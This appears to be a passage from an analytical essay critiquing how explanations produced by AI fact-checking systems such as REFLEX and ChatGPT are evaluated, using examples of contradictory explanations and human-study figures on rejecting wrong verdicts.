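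The comparison between systems is odd as well. On LIAR-RAW, the best version of the system scored 1.77 for misleadingness (lower is better), while ChatGPT, which was given the correct verdicts to explain, scored 1.85. The system's own verdicts had a macro F1 of about 0.44. Explanations of so many wrong verdicts are unlikely to be less misleading, so GPT-3.5 was probably rating something else, such as how reasonable the text sounded. By contrast, ten students who rated explanations for 30 claims from RAW-FC, the other main dataset, gave ChatGPT's explanations of the correct verdicts the best ratings.

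Comparing the signalled label with the true one would be a more direct check than asking a model for a rating, but it would still miss explanations that reach the right verdict for false reasons. One true claim in *REFLEX* is that the actor Tom Hanks is related to the television presenter Fred Rogers. Before the adjustment, the model explained that their paternal grandmothers were sisters. Afterwards, it explained that Hanks's mother was Rogers's first cousin once removed, and also that Rogers was Hanks's great-great-uncle. These accounts can't all be right, yet a language model that compared the two explanations called the second "clear and accurate". Both explanations would pass the label check, and both would probably earn the FaithLens reward.

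### How an explanation can expose a mistake

One argument for label agreement is that an explanation can help somebody spot a wrong verdict by conveying it accurately. When people in the ChatGPT experiment reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 40.7 per cent of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true but elaborately worded claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One person remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

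But explanations get no credit for this kind of help when they are scored by label agreement. If a reader went by the facts about Hughes and answered "true", the explanation would count as unfaithful because the verdict was "false". It would count as faithful only if the reader went by the first sentence, missed the contradiction and answered "false". Making explanations consistent with their verdicts, as *REFLEX* aims to do, is normally an improvement, but when the verdict stays wrong, it removes the clue that people used most.

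Reasons that people can check are a better safeguard than accidental contradictions. The model could have explained its verdict on Spanish speakers by writing that only 10.4 per cent of pupils are English learners, so fewer than 24 per cent can speak Spanish. This explanation would be just as wrong as the original and get the same scores, but it would let a reader notice that many pupils who speak Spanish are also fluent in English, so they aren't English learners.

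To test whether explanations help people notice a verifier's mistakes, an evaluator has to show people cases in which the verifier is wrong and count how often they reject its verdict. In the ChatGPT experiment, people rejected wrong verdicts 35 per cent of the time with the explanation and 54 per cent with the passages, so an explanation meant to expose mistakes would have to raise the rate above 54 per cent.
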